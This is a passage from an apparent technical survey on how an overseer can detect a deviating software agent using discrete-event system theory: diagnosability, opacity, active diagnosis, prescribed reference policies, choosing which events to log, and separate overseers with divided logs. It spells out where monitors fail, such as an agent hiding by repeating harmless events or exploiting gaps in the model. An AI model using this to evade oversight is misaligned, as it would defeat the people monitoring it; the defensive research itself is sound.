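- If the observer does not know the policy, t may be any non-secret run in L(G). It need not be possible under the policy, as long as the system could physically produce it.
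- If the observer knows the policy, t must be in L(S/G).

Since L(S/G) is contained in L(G), knowing the policy can rule out innocent explanations for an observation but cannot add any. A system that is opaque to an observer who knows the policy is therefore also opaque to one who does not, but the converse does not always hold.

In version B, a normal agent can copy data, so a recorded c does not prove that the agent has deviated. Suppose that a supervisor inside the agent's software can see the agent's mode and blocks copying in the normal mode. The remaining runs are exactly those of version A. With the same agent, events and log, an overseer who knows only the agent's abilities still has the estimate {N2, D2} after a copy, while one who knows the supervisor's policy has {D2} and detects every deviation within two events.

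An overseer can detect more by knowing an agent's policy, such as a rule about when a normal agent calls its tools, than by knowing its abilities, such as which tools it can call. If normal agents never break the rule, it can turn an otherwise ambiguous entry into proof.

An overseer can prove a deviation only if no normal run could have produced the same observations, so only the *normal* agent's policy matters for the proof. Knowing how deviating agents behave can instead help show that an agent has not deviated. If the overseer knew that a deviating agent in version C always sends data at the first opportunity, a read with no earlier d would show that the agent was still normal when it began reading.

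### Designing a policy that keeps a secret

When the observer does not know the policy, its state estimates depend only on the original system. A designer can compute these estimates first and then look for a supervisor that prevents the observer from reaching any revealing one. This problem has a complete solution for finite systems, with no restriction on which events the observer and supervisor can see or which ones the supervisor can block.

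If the observer knows the policy, the design problem is circular, because the observer's estimates depend on a policy the designer has not yet chosen. Blocking a run that would reveal one secret may also remove a harmless run that kept another secret hidden, and the designer must then protect that secret too.

Xie, Yin and Li (2022), in *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control Using Nondeterministic Supervisors*, give an example in which this defeats every ordinary supervisor. Their system starts in a secret state, and the supervisor can permit two hidden events, c₁ and c₂. It has four options:

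- If it permits neither, the system stays in the secret starting state.
- If it permits only c₁, a later event reveals a secret, because the harmless run with the same record needed c₂.
- If it permits only c₂, the same problem arises the other way round.
- If it permits both, the system can perform one after the other and reach a state from which a different event reveals the secret.

The supervisor can solve the problem by tossing a coin to decide which one of c₁ and c₂ to permit. The observer knows about the toss but not its result, so whichever event occurs, the observer cannot rule out a run through the other. The system never performs both events at this stage, so the last kind of exposure cannot occur.

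Even a heavily biased coin would do, because opacity takes no account of probabilities.

Xie and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such a *nondeterministic* supervisor whenever one exists, assuming that the supervisor and the observer see the same events. The supervisor knows how each toss came out, so it knows more than the observer. The algorithm therefore has to track both the supervisor's estimate and the set of estimates that the observer thinks the supervisor might have. As Yin notes, this makes the algorithm's complexity doubly exponential. A system with five states has up to 32 sets of states, but about 4.3 billion sets of such sets.

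The hardest case is when the supervisor and the observer have *incomparable* observations, meaning that each sees some event that the other misses. A good decision by the supervisor then depends on what the observer believes. The observer derives that belief from the supervisor's whole policy, including what the supervisor would have done in situations that it knows did not occur. The designer therefore cannot judge one decision until all the others are fixed. According to Yin, it has been an open question for nearly two decades whether any algorithm can decide if a suitable supervisor exists. Known methods either repeat a design step with no guarantee of finishing, or restrict the events that each side can see or control.

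Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors*, solve a version between the known and unknown cases. Their observer does not know the policy in advance but learns each decision when the supervisor issues it, for example by intercepting commands sent over an insecure network.

An observer who overhears the supervisor's decisions can sometimes work out that the system is in a secret state. In one example, the observer sees one event, after which the system could be in any of seven states, and then overhears three decisions. The supervisor issues a new decision only when it sees an event, so at least three more events must have occurred, which leaves only two possible states. One of the decisions blocked the event that leads to the non-secret state, so the system must be in the secret one. The supervisor can protect the secret by permitting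 that event, which means restricting the system less. It then issues the same decisions whichever of the two states the system reaches, so the observer cannot tell them apart.

Cui and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a supervisor whenever one exists, even if the supervisor and the observer each see events that the other does not. The algorithm has to track sets of triples, each containing a true state, an observer's estimate and a current decision, so its size is again doubly exponential in the worst case. An observer who overhears the supervisor's decisions is in general neither stronger nor weaker than one who knows its policy. The first knows which events are permitted now but not what the supervisor will do next, while the second may not know which decision is in force. The two kinds of knowledge coincide if the observer sees everything the supervisor sees.

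| What the observer knows besides the system | Runs that can serve as cover | Finding a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | every run of the system | solved in general |
| each decision, once issued | runs that fit the record and the decisions under some supervisor | solved in general |
| a policy with random choices, but not their outcomes | runs that the policy allows under any outcome | solved if both sides see the same events |
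| a policy without random choices | runs that the policy allows | open for incomparable observations |

The open question is less of an obstacle for an overseer than for a designer who wants to protect a secret. Once someone has written down a finite-memory policy, the controlled system is another finite automaton, so the tests for diagnosability and opacity apply to it directly. An overseer who records which permissions an agent's software grants, and when, can narrow their estimates just as the observer who overhears decisions can.

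### Restricting an agent so that deviations show

Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, use a supervisor for the opposite purpose. They observed that engineers usually add fault detection after designing the controls. Two control programs may do the same job equally well, but only one may let an observer detect faults. They look for a policy that makes the system diagnosable while blocking as little acceptable behaviour as possible. They assume that the supervisor cannot block events it cannot see, so it cannot prevent the switch h and can only make it detectable.

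Extra restrictions can make deviations harder to detect. Suppose that after some event an agent either deviates and then produces x, or takes a harmless hidden step and then produces y. The overseer can tell which happened from the next entry, but a supervisor that blocks both x and y would remove this evidence.

Relaxing restrictions can also make a diagnosable set of runs undiagnosable. A set that contains only deviating runs is trivially diagnosable, and so is a set that contains only non-deviating runs, but their union may not be. There may therefore be no single largest diagnosable set. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* proves that there is a largest one among sets that are *normal*, which means that runs with the same record are either all kept or all removed. Suppose two normal sets meet the same deadline for detection. If a deviating run in either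 set has passed the deadline, every run with the same record also belongs to that set, so all of them contain the deviation. The union therefore meets the deadline too.

An example in *Optimal Constructions for Active Diagnosis*, by Haar, Haddad and colleagues, shows why the fixed deadline matters. A normal agent produces a and b in any order. A deviating agent can produce any number of b's, but after its first a it can produce only a third event, which a normal agent never produces. Without control, the deviating agent can hide by repeating b forever. The overseer can prevent this by refusing b after n b's in a row. Either agent must then produce an a, and a deviating agent exposes itself at the next step, so detection takes at most n + 2 observations.

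With a small limit n, the overseer detects deviations quickly but interferes more with normal work. A larger n always allows more behaviour, so no policy is the most permissive unless the overseer sets a deadline. Removing the limit would make the system undiagnosable again. If the limit grew after every run of b's, the overseer would still detect each deviation eventually, but not by a fixed deadline.

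### When refusal brings the agent to a halt

If the overseer refuses a request, the agent may have nothing left to do, and its silence can be evidence. Sampath and colleagues extend the definition of diagnosability to runs that stop, and let the observer draw conclusions from the absence of further events.

This matters in version B, where no log of reads, copies and writes can prove a deviation. Suppose the overseer refuses all requests to copy. After a read, a normal agent can still write its result without a backup. A deviating agent in D1 can only copy at that point, so it stops acting, which reveals the deviation to the overseer.

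Haar and colleagues require that the controller never halt the system. In version B, the agent might be in D1 after any read, so their controller would always have to permit c, and the deviation would stay hidden. Later, Böhm, Haar and colleagues extended the method in *Active Diagnosis with Observable Quiescence* to a controller that can observe when the system has gone quiet.

The overseer can learn from an agent's silence only if normal and deviating agents respond differently to a refusal. In version C, the overseer could refuse reads and leave d as the only permitted event. A normal agent would then have to wait. A deviating agent could send data and expose itself, but if it can also wait, its silence doesn't distinguish it from a normal agent. Even in version B, the method works only because a deviating agent in the model has no alternative to copying. If it could also write without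 copying, it would do so when refused.

### What active diagnosis costs

Haar and colleagues treat active diagnosis as a game. In each round the controller chooses which events to permit, and an opponent then chooses one of them. The controller wins if the resulting record is not ambiguous in the long run.

As in version A, new suspicions may keep replacing old ones while the state estimate stays mixed. The controller therefore keeps three sets of states. The first contains the normal states that fit the record. The second, the watchlist, contains states the agent may have reached by deviating before a certain moment. The third, the waiting room, contains states it may have reached by deviating since then. When the record rules out every state on the watchlist, the controller knows that the agent had not deviated before that moment, and the states in the waiting room become the new watchlist.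 The controller wins if the watchlist empties again and again, or if no normal state is left.

For a model with n states, this construction needs at most 6ⁿ combinations, which is about 60 million for ten states. Haar and colleagues note that the original construction by Sampath and colleagues can be doubly exponential. They also prove that no construction can avoid exponential size in general, and that deciding whether a suitable controller exists is EXPTIME-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve every case, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. Checking whether a finite automaton is already diagnosable takes only polynomial time, so testing a proposed set of restrictions is much easier than finding the best one.

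Even the best controller may need a long time to expose an agent. In one family of models, a deviating agent can repeat every action except one, and forcing it to take that action would reveal the deviation. But a normal agent might be in any of n states where that action is impossible, and forcing it would halt the agent, so the controller must rule out these states first. Each time it rules one out, the agent could again be in any of the lower-numbered ones, so the set of remaining states changes like a binary number counting down. The delay is 2ⁿ + 3 observations, more than a million for n = 20, although the number of states in the model grows only in proportion to n.

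For some models of size proportional to n, achieving the shortest possible delay also requires a controller with at least n! states. Haar and colleagues show that an overseer who accepts up to twice that delay can use a much smaller controller. For any chosen deadline d, their method also builds a controller that permits everything that any controller with that deadline would permit, and detects deviations within 2d + 1 observations.

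Designing a single controller for a system made of several modules may be impractical. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* gives sufficient conditions under which separate supervisors, each designed from the model of one module, together make the whole system diagnosable. Any event that modules share must be observable in all of them or in none. The designer doesn't have to build the joint model to use these conditions, but a system that doesn't meet them may still be made diagnosable.

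The guarantee that active diagnosis provides does not depend on secrecy. The opponent in the game may choose any permitted event, so a winning controller works even against an agent that knows all the controller's rules. The overseer can publish its restrictions without weakening them, provided that the model includes everything the agent can do.

### Prescribing a policy

An overseer can also know the normal policy by writing it. *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) studies an overseer that gives an agent a *reference policy* to follow. This policy must accomplish the overseer's own task with at least a given probability. Among the policies that do, the overseer looks for one that prevents an agent from pursuing a different goal unnoticed.

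The model is a Markov decision process in which the overseer sees the state changes but not the actions behind them. Karabag and colleagues measure how visible a departure is by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the runs of the agent's actual policy and those of the reference policy. This is the average evidence of deviation used for copying rates, added up over a whole run. The overseer solves

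max over π_S of min over π_A of D(runs under π_A ‖ runs under π_S),

where π_S is a reference policy that accomplishes the overseer's task and π_A is any policy that achieves the agent's goal with at least a given probability. The overseer thus judges each reference policy by the least visible departure from it.

In an example with four states, the overseer wants the system to reach state 1 or state 2 with a probability of at least 90%, and the agent wants it to reach state 3 with a probability of at least 10%. If the overseer prescribes action β, the agent can follow it exactly and still meet its goal, so the divergence is zero. If the overseer prescribes action α, the reference policy never leads to state 3. Any policy that meets the agent's goal then produces runs that the reference policy cannot, so the divergence is infinite.

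An infinite divergence means that a deviation sometimes produces proof, but here, as in version A, the proof comes only with the harmful act. To get a warning beforehand, an overseer has to prescribe a policy under which preparations for the act also look different from normal work.

Finding the best reference policy is hard. Karabag and colleagues show that the problem can have several local optima, so a method that improves the policy step by step may stop at one that isn't the best. *A Decentralized Shotgun Approach for Team Deception* (2024) reports that the problem is NP-hard even for a single agent. A simpler method uses a linear program to choose the reference policy least likely to achieve the agent's goal by accident. In one example this gives a divergence of 1.22 nats, compared with 1.30 for the best policy. In other models the gap can be arbitrarily large, because the simpler method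 is based only on whether the agent reaches its goal, not on unusual steps along the way.

The overseer also has to know which goal to guard against. A reference policy that exposes an agent trying to reach state 3 may leave an agent with a different goal many ways to avoid detection.

Prescribing a policy that leaves little to chance can help the overseer detect many concealed goals at once. In version B, normal agents make backups at random, so an agent that copies only slightly more often can go undetected for thousands of rounds. If the overseer instead prescribes a backup in every tenth round and at no other time, a copy in any other round proves that the agent has departed from the policy. An agent that makes all the scheduled backups and also copies in an extra 1% of rounds is then detected after about 100 rounds on average.

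The schedule does not stop an agent from misusing the backups it is supposed to make. It also rules out unscheduled backups, which normal agents may need when work suddenly increases. The overseer can allow exceptions but require a recorded request before each one. A deviating agent can make such requests too, but the overseer can examine each request and refuse it.

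## Choosing which events to record

An overseer who cannot restrict an agent or prescribe its policy may still be able to choose which events to log. In version A, the system is diagnosable if the overseer records copies, and opaque if it records only reads and writes. Recording only copies (c) is enough, because a normal agent never produces an entry, while a deviating one produces its first within three events of switching. However, an empty log does not show whether the agent is working at all.

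### Why a longer list never hides a deviation

Suppose the overseer adds events to the list of those it records. Anyone who has the longer record can obtain the shorter one by deleting entries, so two runs that leave the same longer record must also leave the same shorter one. In symbols, let Σ₁ be a subset of Σ₂, and let P₁ and P₂ be the projections that keep only the events in each set. Then

P₁(s) = P₁(P₂(s)), so P₂(s) = P₂(t) implies P₁(s) = P₁(t).

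Recording more events can distinguish runs that used to look alike, and runs that already had different records will still have different records. A system that is diagnosable with Σ₁ is therefore also diagnosable with the larger set Σ₂, and detection takes no more events than before.

The overseer should therefore start by testing the model with every recordable event in the log. If the system fails that test, as versions B and C do, no selection of events will help. If it passes, the overseer can look for events to leave out. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any event makes it insufficient. A set is sufficient exactly when it contains a minimal one, so a list of the minimal sets is enough to identify every sufficient set.

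This argument assumes a fixed model and accurate entries. An agent that learns that the overseer records copies may find another way to take the data, and the calculation no longer applies if the model omits that method. Sensor readings may also be wrong. *Selecting Observation Platforms for Optimized Anomaly Detectability under Unreliable Partial Observations* (Lin, Garcia and Yoo, 2011) examines how to choose sensors in that case while balancing cost against performance.

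### A worked example

Suppose an agent can deviate in three ways, and that recording an event uses resources such as storage or staff time. Event c is copying data, n is opening a network connection and u is using an employee's account. Normal agents in this example do none of these things. The agent keeps producing c and n after deviation 1, n and u after deviation 2, and u and c after deviation 3. Recording c uses 1 unit of resources, recording n uses 5 and recording u uses 2.

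| Recorded events | Cost | Deviation that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 2 |
| u | 2 | 1 |
| c, u | 3 | none |
| n | 5 | 3 |
| c, n | 6 | none |
| n, u | 7 | none |
| c, n, u | 8 | none |

The best choice is {c, u}, with a cost of 3. All three pairs are minimal, but the highest cost is more than twice the lowest.

The overseer can easily find a minimal set by starting with all the events, removing them one at a time, and putting an event back if the system is no longer diagnosable without it. This takes only one diagnosability test per event, but the result depends on the order. Removing n first leads to {c, u}, while removing c first leads to {n, u} at a cost of 7. Trying to remove the highest-cost event first finds the lowest-cost set here, but not always. Suppose one event costs 5 and exposes every deviation, and two others cost 4 each and each expose a different half of the deviations.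 This rule discards the first event and keeps the other two, for a total cost of 8 instead of 5.

To find the cheapest set, the overseer can write the problem as an *integer program*, which minimises a sum subject to linear conditions on whole numbers. Let x_c be 1 if the overseer records c and 0 otherwise, and likewise for n and u. The program is then:

- minimise x_c + 5x_n + 2x_u
- subject to x_c + x_n ≥ 1, x_n + x_u ≥ 1 and x_u + x_c ≥ 1.

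Each condition stands for one deviation, and requires the overseer to record at least one event that exposes it.

### Why the cheapest set is hard to find

*NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems* (Yoo and Lafortune, 2002) proves that deciding whether some set of at most k recorded events makes a system diagnosable is NP-complete. A program can check any proposed set quickly by searching for two matching runs. But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the smallest set for every model.

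Given any list of groups of events, a modeller can build an agent with one deviation for each group, which any event in that group exposes. A sufficient record must then include at least one event from each group. Finding the smallest such record is the *hitting set* problem, which is NP-hard. Trying every set of events soon becomes impractical, since 20 kinds of event give about a million sets and 50 give about 10¹⁵.

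In real systems, recording only one type of event may not be enough to expose a deviation. Suppose that in every round a normal agent requests approval and then acts, while a deviating agent acts first and requests approval afterwards. A log of requests alone looks the same for both agents, as does a log of actions alone. Only a log of both events distinguishes the agents, because it shows the order in which the events occurred.

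The integer program can still handle this case, but each condition now corresponds to a way of hiding a deviation rather than to a deviation. If the actions go unrecorded, the deviating agent's requests match a normal agent's, so the overseer must record x. If the requests go unrecorded, its actions match, so the overseer must also record q. In general, each cycle in the verifier that lets a deviation stay hidden adds the condition that the overseer must record at least one of the events that one copy performs while the other waits.

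The verifier may contain too many such cycles to list, but a program can collect the conditions as it needs them. It finds the cheapest set of events that meets the conditions so far and tests whether the system is diagnosable with that set. If not, the test produces a cycle, which adds a new condition, and the program repeats the search. If the copies never move separately on a recordable event in that cycle, no selection is sufficient.

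In *Approximating the Minimal Sensor Selection for Supervisory Control*, Rohloff, Khuller and Kortsarz (2005) use a similar idea for a related property, whether a controller sees enough to know when it must block an event. They draw a graph in which each point combines the true state with what the controller may mistakenly believe. Each arrow's colour stands for an event, and recording that event removes every arrow of that colour. The task is to find the cheapest set of colours whose removal cuts every path from the start to a point where the controller would make a wrong decision.

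In one of their examples, recording event α alone is sufficient, and so is recording any two of the events β, γ and λ. The costs are 7 for α, 4 for β, 5 for γ and 2 for λ. The smallest sufficient set is therefore {α}, but the cheapest is {β, λ}, at a cost of 6.

An overseer might settle for a set whose cost is close to the minimum. If it has an explicit list of m conditions, it can repeatedly add the event that meets the most remaining conditions per unit of cost. The total cost is at most about 1 + ln m times the minimum. In the worked example, this rule picks c and then u, which together form the minimum-cost set.

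For the coloured graphs, probably no efficient algorithm finds good approximations. Rohloff and colleagues translate a covering problem called MIN-REP into such a graph. No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate MIN-REP within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)), for any ε > 0, unless every NP problem has an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial. This factor grows faster than any fixed power of log n. The result concerns control, so it does not by itself settle how well one can approximate the cheapest set for diagnosability.

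These are worst cases, and exact methods can still work on models of moderate size. Santoro (2013), in *Obtaining Minimum Bases for Fault Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems Using Verifiers*, computes the minimal sets from verifiers and reports that one of the resulting methods has lower computational complexity than earlier ones.

### Certifying that an agent kept to its plan

Sometimes an agent announces in advance what it will do, and the overseer only has to check whether it did so. Rahmani, Shell and O'Kane (2021), in *Sensor selection for detecting deviations from a planned itinerary*, look for the fewest sensors that make this check possible. Their agent moves through doors between regions of a building, but the regions could equally represent computer systems, and the doors could represent calls from one system to another.

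The first of the model's two parts is a *world graph*, which has a point for each region and an arrow for each way of moving between regions. Each arrow is labelled with the sensor events that the move would trigger. An occupancy sensor detects when someone enters or leaves a region, and a beam sensor detects that someone crossed a line, but not in which direction. One sensor may cover several places. The second part is a finite automaton that accepts exactly the routes in the plan, which Rahmani and colleagues call the *itinerary*.

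A selection M of sensors certifies the itinerary if no permitted route r and no possible but forbidden route t leave the same record:

β(r, M) ≠ β(t, M),

where β(r, M) is the sequence of readings that the sensors in M produce along r. This requirement is stricter than diagnosability, because the overseer must reach a verdict as soon as the agent finishes, and must be able to clear an agent as well as accuse it.

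To check a selection, a program combines the world graph with the itinerary automaton and searches for two routes that produce the same readings, one that fits the plan and one that does not. This takes polynomial time. Finding the smallest selection is NP-complete, which Rahmani and colleagues prove by encoding the *set cover* problem as a building. The set cover problem is to choose the fewest subsets from a given collection that together contain all n elements.

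In the translation, each element becomes a room along a corridor, and each subset an occupancy sensor that covers the rooms in that subset. There are also n + 1 beams across the corridor. The plan is to walk down the corridor and visit every room once, in order. The overseer needs all the beams to be sure that the agent did not turn back, and at least one selected occupancy sensor covering each room to be sure that it went in. Some selection of k + n + 1 sensors therefore suffices exactly when k subsets cover all the elements.

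Their algorithm is again an integer program. It has one variable for each sensor and one for each pair of states. Each pair's variable indicates whether two routes with the same sensor readings can reach that pair. The constraints propagate this information from pair to pair and rule out any reachable pair in which one route satisfies the plan and the other does not.

Rahmani and colleagues tested the program on the floor plan of a university department with seven sensors, and it took less than five seconds for each of six itineraries. A single sensor could certify that the agent stayed out of one room. When the itinerary allowed only one route into room D, no selection of sensors could certify it, because a similar route into the neighbouring room C always produced the same readings. When the itinerary allowed both routes, five sensors could certify it. An overseer who cannot distinguish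 two behaviours can therefore sometimes restore certainty by permitting both, if both are harmless.

In a larger test, the task was to choose which countries' mobile networks a researcher would have to pay for to check that tracked eagles circle the Caspian Sea. The map had 45 cells and the "sensors" were ten countries, of which six were enough. Building the integer program took about 735 seconds, and finding the best selection took another 270. The software had found a usable selection of eight countries after 176 seconds. The test shows that the method works on a fairly large map, but because ten sensors allow only 1,024 selections, it gives little evidence of how the method would perform with a hundred sensors.

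### Recording different events at different times

With a fixed list, the overseer may have to record an event for months even though it matters only briefly. A *dynamic observer* chooses which events to watch next after each event it records. Cassez and Tripakis (2010), in *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers*, model it as an automaton in which each state specifies the set of events to watch. When an event outside that set occurs, the observer does not record it and stays in the same state.

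In an example from *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems*, a fault appears as event a followed by either b or c. The observer first watches only a, and once a has occurred, it watches only b and c. With a clock, the observer never has to watch more than one event at a time. Because b can follow only an early a and c only a late one, it watches b if a occurred within the first two time units and c otherwise.

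Checking whether a given finite dynamic observer makes a system diagnosable takes polynomial time. Cassez and Tripakis combine the model with the observer and treat each event as recorded only in states where the observer is watching it. The result is an ordinary finite automaton with at most |X| · |S| states, where S is the observer's set of states, and the usual diagnosability test applies to it.

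Designing a dynamic observer is much harder. Cassez and Tripakis fix a deadline of k events and turn the problem into a game. One player chooses which events to watch, and chooses again whenever a watched event occurs. The other tries to build two runs with the same record, one normal and one in which k events have followed the deviation. If the second player can never do this, the first player's choices describe a working observer.

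The game's solution is a *most permissive observer*. After each record, it lists every set of events that the overseer could watch next and still meet the deadline, so it contains every observer that works. Computing it takes time exponential in the size of the model and in k, and doubly exponential in the number of kinds of event. For five kinds, the term 2^(2^5) is already about 4.3 billion. Cassez and Tripakis left the version without a deadline unsolved.

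The overseer can then choose the cheapest observer from the list. Cassez and Tripakis define the cost of a run with n steps as the average number of events watched,

(1/(n + 1)) · Σ |L(sᵢ)|, for i from 0 to n,

where L(sᵢ) is the set watched after i steps. The cost of an observer is the highest average that it can reach over very long runs. Computing it for a given observer takes polynomial time, while finding the cheapest observer takes about as long as computing the most permissive one.

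*Minimization of Sensor Activation in Discrete-Event Systems with Control Delays* (2023) makes the search easier by allowing the decision to watch an event to depend only on the system's current state, not on how the system got there. A policy is then a list of transitions to watch. This restriction can exclude observers that use the history to watch events less often.

As with active diagnosis, the guarantee holds even if the agent knows the overseer's schedule, provided that the model is complete. Gaps in the model do more harm when the overseer records only a minimal set of events than when it keeps a full log. If it later discovers a way of deviating that the model left out, it can search a full log for signs of that deviation, but it can't recover events that nobody recorded. The overseer should therefore treat a minimal set as a lower limit and record as many other events as it can.

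### When the record reveals too much

Cost is not the only reason to record less. A log detailed enough to expose a deviating agent may also expose the people whose files and accounts the agent handles. Phatak and Shell (2023), in *Sensor selection for fine-grained behavior verification that respects privacy (extended version)*, extend the itinerary model to cover both concerns. They allow two kinds of requirement on a pair of behaviours:

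- *Discrimination*: no run of one behaviour leaves the same record as a run of the other.
- *Conflation*: every run of the first behaviour leaves the same record as some run of the second.

Conflation has the same form as opacity. It protects only the first of two behaviours, in that a person who did the first can always claim to have done the second.

One example is a house with sensors for an elderly resident, Myra. Her carers want to know whether she ends up in the study after lunch without having gone near the pool, and whether she later reaches the dining area after spending time in the kitchen. Four sensors, covering the study, pool, kitchen and dining area, are enough to tell them. But Myra does not want anyone to know about her midnight snacks, so a night with a trip to the kitchen must look the same as a night spent entirely in the bedroom, which rules out the four-sensor solution.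 The smallest selection that meets all the requirements has five sensors, covering the study, the pool, the dining area and the front and back yards.

Protecting privacy can thus require switching to a different, larger set of sensors. Removing a sensor can never break a conflation requirement, for the same reason that adding one can never break a discrimination requirement. If some selection meets both kinds, the overseer can remove sensors until it is minimal for detection, and it will still meet the privacy requirements. The overseer therefore needs to examine only the sets that are minimal for detection, but has to consider all of them, not just the cheapest.

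In the worked example with c, n and u, suppose a log of u would reveal when an employee is at work, which the employer has promised to keep confidential. This rules out both {c, u}, the lowest-cost set, and {n, u}. The overseer then has to record c and n, which doubles the cost from 3 to 6. If a log of n would also reveal something confidential, such as which customers the agent contacts, the overseer can record only c and cannot detect deviation 2.

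A less detailed entry may resolve such a conflict. For example, the log could show that the agent opened a connection, but not to whom. Jiang, Kumar and Garcia (2003), in *Optimal sensor selection for discrete-event systems with partial observation*, treat sensor selection in this more general way. They look for an observation mask that is as coarse as possible while still providing enough information. A mask is a rule that gives some events the same label and may hide others. In the worked example, knowing that the agent opened a connection is enough to expose deviations 1 and 2, so the overseer loses nothing by leaving out the address.

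An observer can also record fewer events by changing what it watches over time. If b matters for detection only after a has occurred, an observer with a fixed list that includes b also records every harmless b before a. A dynamic observer can wait until a occurs before watching for b, which keeps those earlier events out of the log.

The selection problem is NP-complete with discrimination requirements alone, but adding conflation requirements makes it PSPACE-complete. Conflation means checking that every record of one behaviour is also a record of another, the same kind of check as for opacity.

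Phatak and Shell tested an exact search on grids with one sensor for each row and one for each column. For detection alone, either all the row sensors or all the column sensors were enough, but the privacy requirements ruled out the row sensors. Their basic program checked the discrimination requirements first, because each takes less time to check. Starting instead with whichever requirement had rejected the most selections so far cut the running time by 87.6% on average. Large selections usually failed on privacy, so the slower privacy checks often rejected them sooner. On a six-by-five grid, the best selection had three sensors. These grids are small, and the results do not show how the search would perform on a system with hundreds of possible log entries.

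Other work starts with a privacy requirement and adds as much recording as that requirement allows. Yin explains that recording has to be limited because sensors transmit their readings and an intruder may overhear them. Designers therefore look for the best policy for switching sensors on and off while keeping the system opaque, and one way to rank policies is by the sets of events they observe. Such a policy is useful to an overseer only if the events it keeps include a set sufficient for detection. A policy that maximises the number of events might keep ten harmless ones and drop the one that exposes a deviation.

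The conflict between detection and privacy is sharpest when everyone sees the same record. An overseer could instead keep a detailed log and release only part of it, so that detection depends on the full log and privacy towards outsiders depends on the released part. The overseer would then have to choose both what to record and what to release, and according to Yin, nobody has yet studied these two choices together. Releasing only part of the log would also not help Myra if she wants to keep her snacks private from the carer who reads all of it.

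## Divided records and records that can be altered

A well-chosen set of events exposes a deviation only if the entries reach one overseer in order and unchanged. But a file server and a network gateway may keep separate logs, and someone may be able to delete or replace entries before anyone reads them. Both problems change the observation map, and therefore which normal runs fit a record.

### Several overseers, each with its own log

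Suppose overseer i records the events in a set Σᵢ, and let Pᵢ be the projection that keeps only those events. *Co-diagnosability*, which Bollig traces to work by Debouk, Lafortune and Teneketzis in 2000, requires at least one overseer to recognise each deviation from its own log:

(∃n) (∀s in L(G) that contains h) (∀t with st in L(G) and |t| ≥ n) (∃i) (∀ω in L(G) with Pᵢ(ω) = Pᵢ(st)): ω contains h.

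Which overseer recognises the deviation may depend on the run. With only one overseer, the definition is the same as diagnosability.

Overseers who keep separate records can all miss a deviation that would be obvious in a joint log. The agent in the earlier example normally requests approval (q) before it acts (x), but after the switch it acts first. Detecting this requires a log that shows the order of both events, so two overseers will miss it if one records only requests and the other only actions.

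Combining the two logs later may not help, because after any number of complete rounds they contain as many requests as actions for either kind of agent. A comparison in the middle of a round would show one action too many, but only if both logs were up to date then. To recognise this deviation reliably, the overseers have to preserve the order of the entries, for example with timestamps from a shared clock.

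Other deviations can be detected by comparing only the number of entries in each log. An example in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (Tripakis and Rudie, 2021) fits an agent that stops requesting approval (q) but keeps acting (x). After q, x, x, the log of requests has one entry, as it would after q, x, and the log of actions has two, as it would after q, x, q, x. Neither overseer can tell from their own log that anything is wrong, but together they can see that there are more actions than requests.

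| Deviation | One log, in order | Separate logs, compared without their order | Each log alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| acting before requesting approval | exposed | hidden after each full round | hidden |
| acting without requesting approval | exposed | exposed | hidden |
| copying in version A, with c in one of the logs | exposed | exposed | exposed |

Dividing the record also makes it harder to clear normal agents. A single overseer who can detect every deviation can also establish that an agent was normal up to some earlier point, but Bollig notes that this does not hold for several overseers. Suppose a deviating agent either keeps opening network connections or keeps using an employee's account, and a normal agent does neither. One overseer records connections, the other records account use, and both record completed tasks. Together they detect every deviation. But when the agent is normal,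 each overseer must allow for a deviation that only the other would see, so neither can establish that the agent was normal.

### Testing separate overseers

*The Complexity of Codiagnosability for Discrete Event and Timed Systems* (Cassez, 2010) shows that a failure of co-diagnosability consists of a deviating run and, for each overseer, a normal run that leaves the same entries in that overseer's log. The normal runs may differ between overseers, as the runs (q, x) and (q, x, q, x) did above.

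The test therefore extends the verifier by joining one deviating copy of the model to a separate normal copy for each overseer. Each normal copy has to match the deviating one only on the events that its overseer records. The system fails the test if the deviating copy can continue forever after the switch. With m overseers and a model of k states, there are up to about kᵐ⁺¹ combinations. For 20 states, that is 8,000 combinations with two overseers and about 200 trillion with ten.

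The test takes polynomial time for any fixed number of overseers, but Cassez proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete when that number can grow, improving on an earlier exponential-time bound. The proof reduces the problem of deciding whether several automata all accept some common sequence to this one. The agent deviates after a sequence that the first automaton accepts. A normal agent can imitate any of the other automata, but it must first produce an event that marks which one, and exactly one overseer misses that event. That overseer confuses the deviating run with a normal one if the marked automaton accepts the same sequence. No overseer detects the deviation exactly when all the automata accept the sequence.

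Moreira, Jesus and Basilio described their 2011 test for co-diagnosability as polynomial, but Zhang points out that it takes exponential time. A polynomial test is unlikely to exist, because the problem is PSPACE-hard even for systems that never halt and have no unrecorded loops. Zhang adds that they never explicitly defined the product for two or more overseers. Bollig's lecture notes list polynomial-time procedures for co-diagnosability, but these are polynomial only if the number of overseers is fixed.

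### When no algorithm can find a reporting scheme

Overseers who cannot individually recognise a deviation might each report to a common office, which combines the reports and decides whether to raise an alarm. The designer wants to know whether any such scheme would work.

If each overseer sends its complete log without timestamps, the office can distinguish bad runs from good ones exactly when no bad run looks the same as a good one to *every* overseer. Tripakis and Rudie call this property joint observability and report that Tripakis proved it undecidable in 2001. Yin reports in *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (2026) that Sengupta and Tripakis proved the corresponding diagnosis problem undecidable in 2002.

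This problem is harder than co-diagnosability, even though the office knows more than any one overseer, because counterexamples are harder to find. For co-diagnosability, each normal run has to match the deviating run in only one log. For joint observability, a single normal run has to match all the logs, but it may produce the entries in a different order, so it could be a thousand requests ahead of the deviating run and a thousand actions behind. A search that builds the two runs together has to store this backlog, which has no upper limit, so a finite set of pairs is not enough.

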